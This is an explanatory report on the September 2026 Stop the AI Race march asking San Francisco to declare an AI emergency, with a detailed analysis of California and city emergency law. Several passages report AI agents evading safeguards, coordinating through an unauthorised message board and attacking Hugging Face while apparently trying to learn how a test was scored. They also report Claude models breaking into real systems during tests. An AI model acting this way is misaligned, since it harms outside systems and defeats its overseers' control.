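# The demand that San Francisco declare a local AI state of emergency, September 2026

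## What did the protesters ask San Francisco to do?

On the morning of Thursday, September 17, 2026, a campaign group called Stop the AI Race held a protest march in San Francisco. The group wanted Mayor Daniel Lurie and the city's Board of Supervisors to declare an emergency over artificial intelligence and halt the most advanced AI development in the city. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, both have their headquarters there, about a 45-minute walk apart according to the marchers' timetable.

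Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Critics of the race to build these models disagree about many things, including how bad the outcome might be, but they all worry that companies are making AI more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control it. Some want the companies to pause until safety research catches up, while others want the work to end for good. Both groups have protested in San Francisco, and both took their case to City Hall in 2026.

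The protesters used "state of emergency" to mean a declaration by the city, but in California law the Governor proclaims a state of emergency. A city or county may instead proclaim a local emergency, a formal status for times when disaster or extreme peril threatens people or property within its borders.

### The wording of the demand

The clearest written version of the demand is in a short Effective Altruism Forum post by Michaël Trazzi, the founder of Stop the AI Race, who announced the march a few days ahead. Trazzi wrote that the marchers wanted two things from the mayor and the Board: to "declare an AI Emergency", and to "enforce a pause" on building frontier models in the city. Later in the post, Trazzi worded the second request differently, asking the city to enforce "a full pacing" of that development.

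The protesters asked San Francisco to declare a state of emergency and to enforce a pause. The second request is much larger. A city can declare an emergency fairly easily, but enforcing a pause means ordering private companies to stop their main line of work and having some way to make them comply.

The switch from "pause" to "pacing" also matters because a city lawyer trying to turn the post into an order would have to choose between them. "Pacing" was a common word in the AI debate that month, and it usually meant slowing the development of stronger models to a rate that safety research can match, rather than stopping it. Trazzi seems to have treated the two as the same thing, and "full pacing" probably just means a pause.

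That lawyer would have little else to go on. No public text appears to spell out what the declaration should contain, and there is no sign that the organisers handed the mayor or the Board a draft, a petition or a proposed resolution. Several things are therefore open:

- which models count as frontier models, and who decides;
- whether "development in San Francisco" covers a model that engineers in the city design and direct but that runs on computers somewhere else;
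- how long the pause lasts, and what would end it;
- what happens to a company that carries on.

Such omissions are normal in a protest slogan, which has to be short. But any judgement about whether the city could do what the protesters asked depends partly on what one assumes about the missing details.

### The march

Trazzi scheduled a 9:00 a.m. rally at OpenAI, in the Mission Bay district. The marchers would leave for Anthropic at 10:00, rally there at 10:45, leave at 11:00 and finish with a rally at City Hall at 11:30. Trazzi also invited employees of the AI companies to join the call for the declaration.

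The protest fell on the last day of Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Kafton (2026), in *Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on*, reported for the television station KTVU that AI was the subject on the minds of attendees, speakers and hosts at the three-day event. The timing was good for a protest that wanted attention from the technology industry and the cameras that follow it.

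Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, also for KTVU, put the morning gathering at about two dozen people. Dreamforce was not a stop on Trazzi's schedule. The title probably mentions it because Anthropic's office on Howard Street is a few blocks from the Moscone Center, where Salesforce usually holds the conference. Three rallies were planned that day, so the crowd at City Hall may have been larger or smaller than the morning one.

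Two dozen protesters is far fewer than the hundreds who joined the group's summer march. The timing surely explains some of the drop. The group held its March and July marches on Saturdays from noon, whereas this protest began at nine on a working Thursday. Trazzi described it as a "rapid-response" protest, and Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, told readers of the local news site SFist about it only two days beforehand. With so few protesters, the mayor and supervisors probably felt little pressure that day, but the turnout is weak evidence of how many people in San Francisco support the demand.

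### Stop the AI Race and Stop AI

A second group, Stop AI, has a nearly identical name but a different goal. KALW (2025), a public radio station in San Francisco, described Stop AI as a nonviolent group seeking a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The local news site Gazetteer SF described the goal more broadly, as a permanent international ban on developing any AI. Under either description, the ban would not depend on what any company agrees to. Members of Stop AI believe that continued development will probably lead to human extinction. By that reasoning, a temporary halt would only delay the problem.

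Stop the AI Race has asked for less. Its standing demand is that each company commit to pausing frontier model development if every other major company does the same.

Stop the AI Race made the September 17 demand. Trazzi named it as the organiser and mentioned no partners, but had counted 13 participating groups for the July march.

Stop the AI Race and Stop AI are separate campaigns, but they overlap and are easy to confuse. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, spoke at the first Stop the AI Race march. He also spoke at a Stop AI press conference on the steps of City Hall, where, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), Stop AI's press coordinator called Evitable loosely affiliated with the group.

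The two groups differ more in their methods than in their speakers. Stop the AI Race registers people for marches with a published timetable. Stop AI has run a monthly protest, but its members have also blocked office doors and gone to court for it. One member, Guido Reichstadter, held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in 2025. He wanted a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and ended the strike without getting a reply.

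### What the earlier marches asked for

Until September, Stop the AI Race addressed its demands to company executives. For its march on March 21, 2026, it asked Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to commit to a conditional global AI pause. The route ran from Anthropic to OpenAI to Musk's company xAI. Campbell (2026) reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that dozens of people gathered outside Anthropic at the start.

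The July 11 march made the same demand but took a different route, from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trazzi had expected about 200 people, and quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that roughly half would come from Alexander's own circle and half from groups that oppose data centres. In *Photos*, a picture report for the news site Mission Local, Hunter (2026) put the turnout in the hundreds.

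The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march. Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) describes the demand: the head of every major AI lab must publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same". Sloan admired the demand's elegance and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

Executives who say they would like to slow down usually add that they can't, because a rival would overtake them. The conditional pause answers that objection. A company that promises it has to pause only if every other company makes the same promise, and then nobody gets overtaken. According to the event page for the July march, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Amodei was less definite at Davos, saying he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were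 involved.

The September demand drops the condition. If San Francisco enforced a pause, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop work in the city whether or not other developers stopped. Google DeepMind and xAI also have offices in San Francisco, so the order might cover some of their work, but not what they do elsewhere. It would not apply to developers in China, whom Trazzi had taken care to include in the condition in July. A pause in one city would therefore let some developers continue while others had to stop, which the conditional pause was meant to avoid.

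In March, Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to a conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI". In September, the marchers asked for enforcement even though no agreement was in place.

Trazzi's announcement does not reconcile the two positions, but there are at least two ways to do so. The city's pause could be a stopgap until a larger government acts. Alternatively, a declaration by the two companies' home city might embarrass state or federal officials into acting. The stopgap reading fits what Trazzi wrote better, since the stated reason for going to the city was that Washington had not responded. On either reading, the demand makes more sense as a first step than as a complete policy.

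### Why the campaign turned to the city

Trazzi explained that in the preceding week Amodei and Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, had both called for government intervention to control the pace of frontier AI development. The US government had "yet to answer their calls", he wrote, so the marchers would ask local authorities to step in.

Those calls came in an unusually tense month for the industry. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois urged the leading AI companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. Wiener was the state senator behind SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency and catastrophic risk for developers of frontier AI. The legislators were reacting to reports that OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on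 their own, had got around safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California State Senate press release on the letter, OpenAI was at the time unveiling GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability that the company rates as "critical". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported in its newsletter that the researcher Jacob Coxon also quit Anthropic in September, warning that AI could lead to human extinction. By September 15, as Barmann noted, Amodei had endorsed slowing the race down and OpenAI had announced that it was postponing its planned public share sale.

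This was a good moment to argue that something had to be done, but less clearly a reason for the city to do it. Trazzi's complaint that Washington had not answered implies that the executives were appealing to the national government, and nothing suggests that either man had a mayor in mind. The three legislators, who unlike a mayor can write state law, asked for a voluntary agreement with independent verification. Stop the AI Race used the alarm all of these people had expressed to demand a stronger remedy, compulsory and immediate, from a lower level of government.

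Stop AI, by contrast, came to City Hall through a criminal case. On February 22, 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices on Third Street, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. Police arrested Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley and one of the group's lead organisers, and prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanours: trespassing, unlawful assembly, obstructing a business and failing to disperse at the scene of a riot. Other members had been arrested since 2024, but Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial in San Francisco.

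Before the trial, Kaufmyn said her lawyer would argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. The defence appeals to protesters who think AI may kill everyone because it makes the danger of AI a question for the court. Kaufmyn's side had also subpoenaed Altman to give evidence, but a challenge to the subpoena succeeded in December 2025. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness.

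The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the verdict on June 9, 2026, in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety as a means to an end. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, starting on August 14. The judge also imposed fines, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Democracy Now!, a news programme, has since reported that she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

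Kaufmyn announced the change of direction to a crowd of about 20 at a press conference outside City Hall after the sentencing. She said the group had already begun to demonstrate there because the people inside are "the ones that need to stop those companies". Her remark, reported in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, is the plainest explanation from either group of why a campaign against companies turned to the city government. The stay-away order makes another blockade of OpenAI difficult for Kaufmyn personally, but by her account the group had started to turn towards City Hall before the order.

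Kaufmyn hoped to win over all of the supervisors, especially the Board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from the City College of San Francisco, where she had taught and organised workers while he sat on the governing board. She wanted the supervisors to support Stop AI's call for a ban. She did not mention an emergency declaration in her reported remarks. The two groups seem to have arrived at the same building separately, and the idea of using emergency powers appears to have come from Stop the AI Race.

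The mayor heads San Francisco's executive branch, runs the city's departments, proposes laws and a budget, and signs or vetoes what the Board of Supervisors passes. The Board is the city's legislature and has eleven members elected by district. It votes on ordinances, which are binding local laws, and on resolutions, many of which only state an opinion.

The officials the marchers were addressing had already used the language of emergency. Lurie's first bill as mayor was a Fentanyl State of Emergency Ordinance, which the supervisors passed by ten votes to one (San Francisco Mayor's Office, *Mayor Lurie, Supervisors celebrate overwhelming vote*). On September 10, 2026, a week before the march, Lurie called the city's rising rents an "emergency" too, in Alamo Square Park. Mission Local (2026) reported that the AI boom had driven median rents up by 26 percent in a year, and that eviction notices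 had risen by 44 percent.

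## Who can declare an emergency in San Francisco, and how?

Lurie's remark about rents had no legal effect. An emergency has legal force in San Francisco only when someone authorized to proclaim it does so formally, and the Board of Supervisors usually has to agree within a week. The rules come from three texts. The California Emergency Services Act, in the state's Government Code, defines emergencies and sets the deadlines. The City Charter, San Francisco's equivalent of a constitution, lets the mayor act in an emergency, subject to a check by the Board. Chapter 7 of the city's Administrative Code links the two by naming the mayor as the official who proclaims an emergency.

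### Five acts that people call "declaring an emergency"

The Emergency Services Act covers three kinds of emergency: a state of war emergency, a state of emergency and a local emergency. Section 8558 of the Government Code defines them, and a "local AI state of emergency" is not among them. The protesters' phrase mixes the city's term with the Governor's. Officials could still grant the demand under another name, but they would first have to decide which act the protesters wanted. People commonly use "declaring an emergency" for any of these five:

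| Act | Who does it | What the Board of Supervisors does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local emergency | The mayor | Ratifies it within 7 days, or it lapses | Until the mayor or the Board ends it, with a review every 60 days |
| Local health emergency | The county health officer | Ratifies it within 7 days, or it lapses | Until the Board ends it, with a review every 30 days |
| State of emergency | The Governor | Nothing | Until the Governor or the Legislature ends it |
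| Ordinance with "emergency" in its title | The Board, subject to the mayor's veto | Passes it | As long as its text provides, but 60 days at most for an "emergency ordinance" |
| Resolution that states an opinion | The Board, subject to the mayor's veto | Passes it | It has no legal force to expire |

A local emergency best fits Trazzi's demand. He addressed it to the mayor and the Board together, and a local emergency needs both. He also wanted the city to enforce something, which rules out a resolution that only expresses concern.

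The health officer's power is attractive because it involves the Board less, but it covers only certain threats. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, two deputy city attorneys explained in a memorandum to the mayor and the supervisors, *Process for Board of Supervisors Action on Emergency Orders*, that the Board must ratify the health officer's declaration but has no vote on the orders that follow (Pearson and Russi, 2020). For the declaration, state law requires an imminent and proximate threat that a communicable disease, chemical agent, non-communicable biological agent, toxin or radioactive agent will enter the area. An AI model is none of these. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, the health officer could act against the pathogen, but treating the company's research as the thing entering the city would strain the law.

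The city cannot declare the Governor's state of emergency, but it can ask for one. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 8625*, the Governor must find that the conditions in the state definition exist, and must also either receive a request from local officials or find that local authority cannot cope. Section 7.6 of the Administrative Code lets San Francisco's mayor make such a request when local resources are inadequate. A mayor who wanted to take the protesters seriously without issuing any orders could therefore write to the Governor.

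Ordinances cause the most confusion because the Board can pass two kinds that use the word "emergency", and neither proclaims a local emergency. The first is an ordinary ordinance with "emergency" in its title, such as Lurie's fentanyl bill. The word in the title has no legal effect. The second is an "emergency ordinance" under section 2.107 of the Charter, which is a temporary law passed through a faster procedure. The Board can pass either kind without a proclamation from the mayor.

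### How the mayor proclaims a local emergency

Under section 8630 of the California Government Code, only the governing body of a city or county, or an official whom that body has designated by ordinance, may proclaim a local emergency (current text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Government Code*, 2026). San Francisco is a combined city and county whose governing body is the Board of Supervisors.

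Section 7.6 of San Francisco's Administrative Code empowers the mayor, as the designated official, to proclaim the "existence or threatened existence" of a local emergency, and to end it. The words "threatened existence" would matter for a proclamation about AI, since the protesters fear something that has not happened yet. But the city's wording cannot loosen the state's definition of a local emergency, so a proclamation would still have to meet the state's requirements about peril and location.

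The latest amendment listed in section 7.6's history note is from 1999, but other parts of chapter 7 may have changed since. The Commission Streamlining Task Force (2026), which reviewed the city's boards and commissions, recommended a new structure for the Disaster Council, which chapter 7 creates. The Board approved the task force's ordinance on May 19, 2026, and it took effect on June 29. A change to the Disaster Council's membership would not affect who can declare an emergency, because section 7.6 gives the council no part in a proclamation.

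The Charter's emergency clause, paragraph 14 of section 3.100, lets the mayor direct city departments and take other necessary steps in an emergency that threatens the "lives, property or welfare" of the city or its citizens. The next paragraph requires the Board's concurrence for both the declaration and the mayor's actions under it. The mayor must seek that concurrence as soon as reasonably possible.

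None of the three provisions prescribes wording for the proclamation, and Section 8630 does not list required contents. In practice, a mayor needs to identify the danger and connect it to the statutory definition, because the supervisors must decide whether to ratify the proclamation and a judge might later have to decide whether it was lawful. When Mayor London Breed proclaimed a local emergency on February 25, 2020, she tied it to the imminent spread of the coronavirus within the city. A proclamation about AI would need to be as specific, explaining what peril AI posed, to whom in San Francisco, and how soon.

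*Proclamation Process*, a guide from the state's emergency office (Cal OES), tells local governments to issue a proclamation within ten days of a disaster if they will seek money under the California Disaster Assistance Act. The deadline would matter only if San Francisco wanted the state to help pay for damage, and with AI there may be no disaster from which to count the ten days.

### What the Board has to approve, and when

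Once the mayor proclaims a local emergency, the Board of Supervisors has seven days to ratify it. If the Board votes no or doesn't vote, the emergency ends. According to Pearson and Russi, it lapses at the end of the seventh day, along with any authority that depends on the proclamation.

Ratification normally takes six votes, because the Charter defines a majority as a majority of all eleven members, even when seats are empty or members are absent. The emergency clause makes an exception if the emergency itself keeps supervisors away, as an earthquake could. A majority of those immediately available is then enough. This exception probably wouldn't apply to the risk from AI. The clause also frees the Board from its normal notice, posting and agenda requirements, which makes a vote within seven days practical.

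Under the Charter, the Board approves the mayor's orders separately from the emergency declaration, so it could ratify the emergency the protesters demand but reject an order enforcing a pause. Pearson and Russi explain that if a mayor puts five actions into one order, the supervisors can accept three and refuse the other two. They cannot rewrite any of the five. If they supported a pause but thought six months was too long, for example, they would have to reject it and wait for the mayor to send a new version, or pass their own legislation.

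Neither state nor local law sets a deadline for the Board to vote on an emergency order. An order stays in effect until the supervisors accept or reject it, as long as the emergency behind it is still in force. If a mayor ordered a pause, the Board could ratify the emergency proclamation within a week while the order remained in effect without a vote, at least until a supervisor forced one.

After ratification, the Board must review the need for the emergency at least once every 60 days. Cal OES's *Proclamation Guide* (2014) lists a 30-day review, which was correct at the time but is now outdated. The 30-day interval still applies to local health emergencies.

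Under Section 8630, a local emergency cannot last beyond seven days unless the Board ratifies it, but the section sets no such limit if the Board ratifies the emergency and then misses a review. Someone could sue over the missed review, but the emergency would not obviously end by itself.

The mayor can end a local emergency under section 7.6, and the Board can end one by withdrawing its concurrence. State law also requires the Board to proclaim the end at the earliest date that conditions warrant. For an AI emergency, the supervisors would need some test for when the danger from frontier AI had passed, which would be harder to judge than the end of a fire or flood.

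### What the November 2026 election changed

Between the march and November 7, San Francisco voters passed three Charter amendments that Mayor Daniel Lurie backed, Propositions D, E and F (Pho, 2026, *Mayor Daniel Lurie gains power — and loses excuses*). These measures do not make it easier for him to declare an emergency, although news coverage described them as giving the mayor more power.

Proposition F came closest to addressing emergency powers. The City and County of San Francisco's *Strengthening Executive Branch Accountability Initiative Act*, the measure's official text, expands the mayor's authority to hire and remove department heads and permits deputy mayors. It amends section 3.100, which contains the emergency clause, but leaves that clause unchanged, including the requirement that the Board concur. Under section 5 of the measure, voters were changing only the words marked as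 additions or deletions. Lurie therefore gained more control over the people who would carry out an emergency order, but no new power to issue one.

Proposition D rewrote the rules for putting measures on the ballot. It too amends section 3.100, but the *Annotated Legal Text* from GrowSF, a local political advocacy group, marks no change to the emergency clause. Proposition E moves purchasing decisions to the city administrator and raises the threshold for the Board's approval of contracts from $10 million to $25 million, according to KQED's *San Francisco, Proposition E* (2026). It had 63.7 percent of the vote on November 10.

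The ballot also included Proposition A, a measure on city departments and commissions for which Mandelman wrote the official argument. Nothing in its title, as listed in the City and County of San Francisco's *Qualified ballot measures*, suggests a change to emergency powers.

### A worked example

Suppose Lurie had proclaimed a local emergency over AI on the day of the march, Thursday, September 17, 2026. The Board normally meets on Tuesdays, so the calendar would have run as follows.

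| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Thursday, September 17 | Lurie proclaims the emergency, which takes effect |
| Tuesday, September 22 | The Board meets, and six votes ratify the proclamation |
| Thursday, September 24 | The seventh day: without a ratifying vote, the emergency lapses at the end of it |
| Monday, November 16 | The 60th day after the proclamation, and the safest deadline for the first review |
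| Saturday, January 9, 2027 | The deadline for the second review, if the Board held the first on Tuesday, November 10 |

The table's seven-day count starts the day after the proclamation. A stricter count that included September 17 would end on Wednesday, September 23, but a vote on Tuesday, September 22, would be in time either way. The deadline for the first review is also open to argument, because Section 8630 does not specify whether the 60 days run from the proclamation or from the Board's vote. Counting from a vote on September 22 would give the supervisors until November 21.

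If the Board had done nothing, Lurie would have had an emergency for one week. Any order to pause AI development that depended on the proclamation would have lost its legal basis at the end of September 24, leaving little time for the companies to comply or for a court to hear them. The supervisors wouldn't have had to hold a vote against the protesters or defend one.

Section 8630 would not expressly have barred Lurie from then proclaiming the same emergency again on September 25. But the Charter separately requires the Board's consent, and a mayor who renewed the proclamation every week would make that consent meaningless. A court would probably disapprove of such an attempt.

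### If the mayor refuses

The Charter and the Administrative Code both allow the mayor to proclaim an emergency, but neither requires it, and the Board cannot order the mayor to proclaim one. Supervisors who agreed with the protesters would have to act themselves, and could try to do so in several ways.

The most direct route would be for the Board to proclaim the local emergency itself. Section 8630 allows a proclamation by the governing body or by a designated official, and the seven-day limit applies only to the official's. It is less clear whether San Francisco's own law leaves the Board this option. Pearson and Russi wrote that the city had exercised the state-law power by vesting it in the mayor, and they did not discuss a proclamation that began with the Board. Designating an official probably does not remove the Board's own power, because the state statute uses "or" and a legislature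 does not usually lose a power by letting someone else share it.

Even so, the mayor could obstruct an emergency proclaimed by the Board. The Board might need eight votes, two-thirds of its members, to override a veto of its resolution. The mayor would also keep command of the city's departments, so they might do very little under an emergency the mayor opposed, even if it was legally in force.

An emergency ordinance would avoid the dispute over who may proclaim an emergency. According to Pearson and Russi, it needs only one reading and takes effect immediately, whereas an ordinary ordinance needs two readings and usually takes effect only after a 30-day period in which voters can seek a referendum. But an emergency ordinance needs eight votes and expires after 60 days. It must declare that an emergency exists, describe it clearly and concisely, and explain how the ordinance's measures will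 address it. It cannot impose taxes, issue bonds, set salaries or take certain actions on franchises, utility rates and city land.

An emergency ordinance needs eight votes on the Board of Supervisors to pass. The mayor has ten days to veto it, and a veto stops it immediately, but eight votes can also override the veto. If all eight supervisors hold firm, the mayor can only delay the ordinance. Eight votes is a high threshold, but this is the clearest way for the Board to make emergency law against the mayor's wishes. Whether such a law could bind an AI company is a separate question.

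A nonbinding resolution would be much easier to pass. A majority of supervisors could urge Mayor Lurie to proclaim an emergency or ask the Governor to step in, and a veto would draw more attention to the resolution. Board President Mandelman may also be able to make a formal request to the Governor. Section 8625 lets a mayor request a state of emergency for a city and the chair of the board of supervisors request one for a county. Because San Francisco is both a city and a county, Mandelman could argue that he qualifies under the county provision, although the city's own code assigns the request to the mayor.

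The last option is to ask voters to approve a declaration of policy. This is stronger than a resolution because, once voters approve it, the Board has 90 days to take whatever steps within its powers are necessary to carry it out. Until the November election, any four supervisors could put a declaration on the ballot without a Board vote. Under Proposition D, a majority of the Board must agree to submit one.

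Campaigners can still collect signatures without a supervisor's help, but they will need four times as many. The old requirement was 2 percent of registered voters, which the Ballot Simplification Committee's *Changes to Ballot Measure Process* (2026) put at about 10,600 signatures. The new one is 8 percent, or roughly 42,400. The next regular election is in 2028. To get a special election sooner, campaigners would need 10 percent, about 53,000 signatures, and would then normally wait 105 to 120 days for the vote.

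## Does the risk from AI fit the legal definition of an emergency?

A mayor or a Board majority that wanted to act would still need facts that fit the law, because a company that objected could ask a judge to strike the proclamation down. The state's test is in the California Legislature's *Government Code section 8558*. A local emergency must have all of these features:

- "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril to the safety of persons and property";
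- a location "within the territorial limits" of the city or county;
- a cause, which can be one of more than a dozen listed examples or "other conditions";
- a scale that is, or is likely to be, beyond the control of the city's own services, personnel, equipment and facilities, and that requires "the combined forces of other political subdivisions to combat".

"Political subdivisions" here means other cities and counties. The only cause that the section rules out is a labour dispute.

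### The cause and the place

The listed causes include fire, flood, epidemic, riot, drought and cyberterrorism, but not artificial intelligence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018), carried by state senator Bill Dodd, added cyberterrorism, which was still on the list on November 11, 2026. Dodd later carried the Legislature's *CA SB468* (2022), which added attacks using an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics.

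Neither section 8558 nor the 2018 bill defines cyberterrorism. The word ordinarily means a computer attack meant to frighten people or coerce a government. Training a more powerful model doesn't fit that meaning. The July break-in at Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit it either, because it resulted from a test that went wrong rather than a plan to frighten anyone.

The exact label may not matter much, since the list only gives examples. In 2025 both houses of the legislature voted without opposition to add landslides, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as unnecessary. He wrote in his veto message, in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), that the law already covers "comparable events". The legislature dropped the matter in January 2026, according to the California Legislature's *CA AB986* (2025). Newsom's reading does not bind a court, and a landslide resembles an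 earthquake much more than AI does.

But judges have accepted a cause unlike any on the list. In *California Correctional Peace Officers' Association v. Schwarzenegger* (2008), the state Court of Appeal upheld a Governor's declaration of emergency over prison overcrowding, a man-made problem that had built up over years. The definition of a state emergency is worded almost identically to that of a local one, so being a new kind of cause probably doesn't disqualify AI.

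The definition concerns where the peril is, not where it comes from. A wildfire that starts in the next county can endanger a city, and the coronavirus did not originate in San Francisco. The protesters could point to OpenAI and Anthropic working in the city, but that adds nothing to the finding, because if AI endangers everyone, it endangers San Franciscans wherever the companies are. By the same reasoning, every city in California could proclaim the same emergency, which might make a judge wary. The companies' location matters more to the remedy, because the city is more likely to be able to give orders to companies inside its borders.

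### Peril before harm

A city can declare an emergency before harm occurs. San Francisco did so with Breed's 2020 coronavirus proclamation and its 2026 El Niño declaration.

In *Sonoma County Organization of Public/Private Employees v. County of Sonoma*, Perley (1991) wrote for the Court of Appeal that an emergency requires a substantial likelihood of serious harm unless someone acts immediately, and that this expectation must rest on more than speculation. The size of the danger counts as well as its urgency. Perley allowed officials a margin for error because nobody can forecast such things exactly. The case was about whether a county could skip talks with a union, not about section 8558, so it can guide a judge in an AI case but doesn't settle the answer.

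By September 17 there was good evidence that AI companies could lose control of their agents during tests. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on the unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

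Anthropic had disclosed four incidents of its own by September 9. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Staff had told the model it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

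These incidents are documented and recent, which makes them useful to the protesters, but they fall well short of extreme peril to people in San Francisco. The targets were computer systems, and it is hard to name anyone in the city whose physical safety was at risk. The protesters would have to argue that the incidents were a warning, because a similar failure by a more capable model would be much more dangerous.

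The evidence that AI could cause human extinction is mostly expert judgment. Coxon's resignation drew attention to it, and the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter also reported an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, but judged current models low-risk. The march was also in September, so the estimate may have appeared a few days before or after it.

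Suppose the risk is 10 percent over ten years, spread evenly. The chance in any 60-day review period would be about 0.17 percent, or one in 580. That doesn't sound like a substantial likelihood, but if the event would kill everyone in a city of roughly 800,000 people, the expected toll is about 1,400 deaths every 60 days, and cities proclaim emergencies over fires and storms that threaten far fewer people.

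The even spread probably overstates the near-term danger, given Hubinger's view of current models. The two sides would still disagree about whether the result amounts to an emergency. Someone who multiplies the probability of extinction by its severity will see an emergency even when the probability is small, while someone who first asks whether the harm is likely may never consider how severe it would be. Perley treated both the size and the likelihood of the harm as relevant, but a judge applying that opinion would probably want the likelihood shown first.

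Evidence of a more ordinary danger grew after the march:

- In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It called the impact minimal (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).
- Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that many are thought to involve AI.
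- On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency added that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.
- On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

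This could support a new proclamation but could not justify one made on September 17, because a court looks at whether an emergency existed when officials declared it.

### Help from other cities

The last part of the definition is the hardest for the protesters to meet. Oakland can send firefighters after a San Francisco earthquake, and San Jose can send nurses during an epidemic, but it is much less clear what either city could send to combat the development of frontier AI. The companies' critics want someone with authority to stop the work, and extra crews and equipment would not provide that authority.

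The prison case offers a way around this. The court read "combined forces" broadly, to mean the coordinated use of state and local resources, and considered what was likely to happen if nobody dealt with the overcrowding. County jails were already holding convicts whom the state prisons had no room for. Diseases could spread from inmates to the public and burden local health services, and sewage spills threatened drinking water. The Governor did not have to state in the proclamation that outside forces would be necessary, because the facts in it supported that conclusion.

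San Francisco could argue similarly that an AI system might help someone release a pathogen or shut down a power network, and that the city would then need hospitals, police and engineers from across the region. Each step is possible, but in the prison case the harm was already happening. The union that brought that case also didn't dispute the Governor's facts, while OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably dispute the city's.

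The companies could also object to the remedy. If an order from the mayor could end the danger by itself, they could argue that the danger was never beyond San Francisco's control. If it could not, because developers elsewhere would carry on, they could argue that the order was pointless. The second argument is harder to answer, but the city has a fair reply to the first, because the definition concerns services, personnel, equipment and facilities, not legal authority. A stay-at-home order, for example, may slow an epidemic that would otherwise overwhelm local hospitals.

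### An attack on the city's own systems

Suppose instead that an AI-enabled attack disabled San Francisco's emergency call centre. People in the city would be in immediate danger from something very close to a listed cause. Neighbouring counties could take calls and the state could send specialists. If the attackers were criminals who wanted a ransom, calling the attack "terrorism" would be a stretch, but the list is open-ended and would probably still cover it.

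The city might not have to show a need for outside help. Weingart (2026), in *Fix the City, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles*, described section 8558 as covering either specific events, such as floods and fires, or "other conditions" that a city cannot handle without assistance. On that reading, the requirement for combined forces applies only to unlisted causes, so it would apply to frontier AI development but not to cyberterrorism, which is listed. The prison case doesn't settle the point because it involved an unlisted cause, although the judges there wrote as if the requirement applied to every state of emergency.

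An emergency of this sort would do little to support the protesters' main demand. It would justify restoring the call centre and protecting other systems, but a pause at OpenAI would make sense only if OpenAI's models or agents had played some part in the attack. The British agency found that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Pausing the development of new models in San Francisco would not remove any of these.

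### The Charter's looser test

San Francisco also has its own, much broader definition. The emergency clause in the city's Charter does not list causes or require help from other cities. Section 7.6 of the city's Administrative Code refers to this clause, not to section 8558.

A proclamation that rests on the Charter alone may not have to meet the state test, and *Fix the City* is the best authority for that view. A Los Angeles ordinance lets the mayor declare a housing or homelessness emergency. Mayor Karen Bass used it in July 2023, and a group called Fix the City sued, arguing that homelessness is not a ground for a local emergency under state law. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld the ordinance. Justice Weingart reasoned that the state act lets cities proclaim the emergencies it describes but doesn't stop them from creating other kinds under their own powers.

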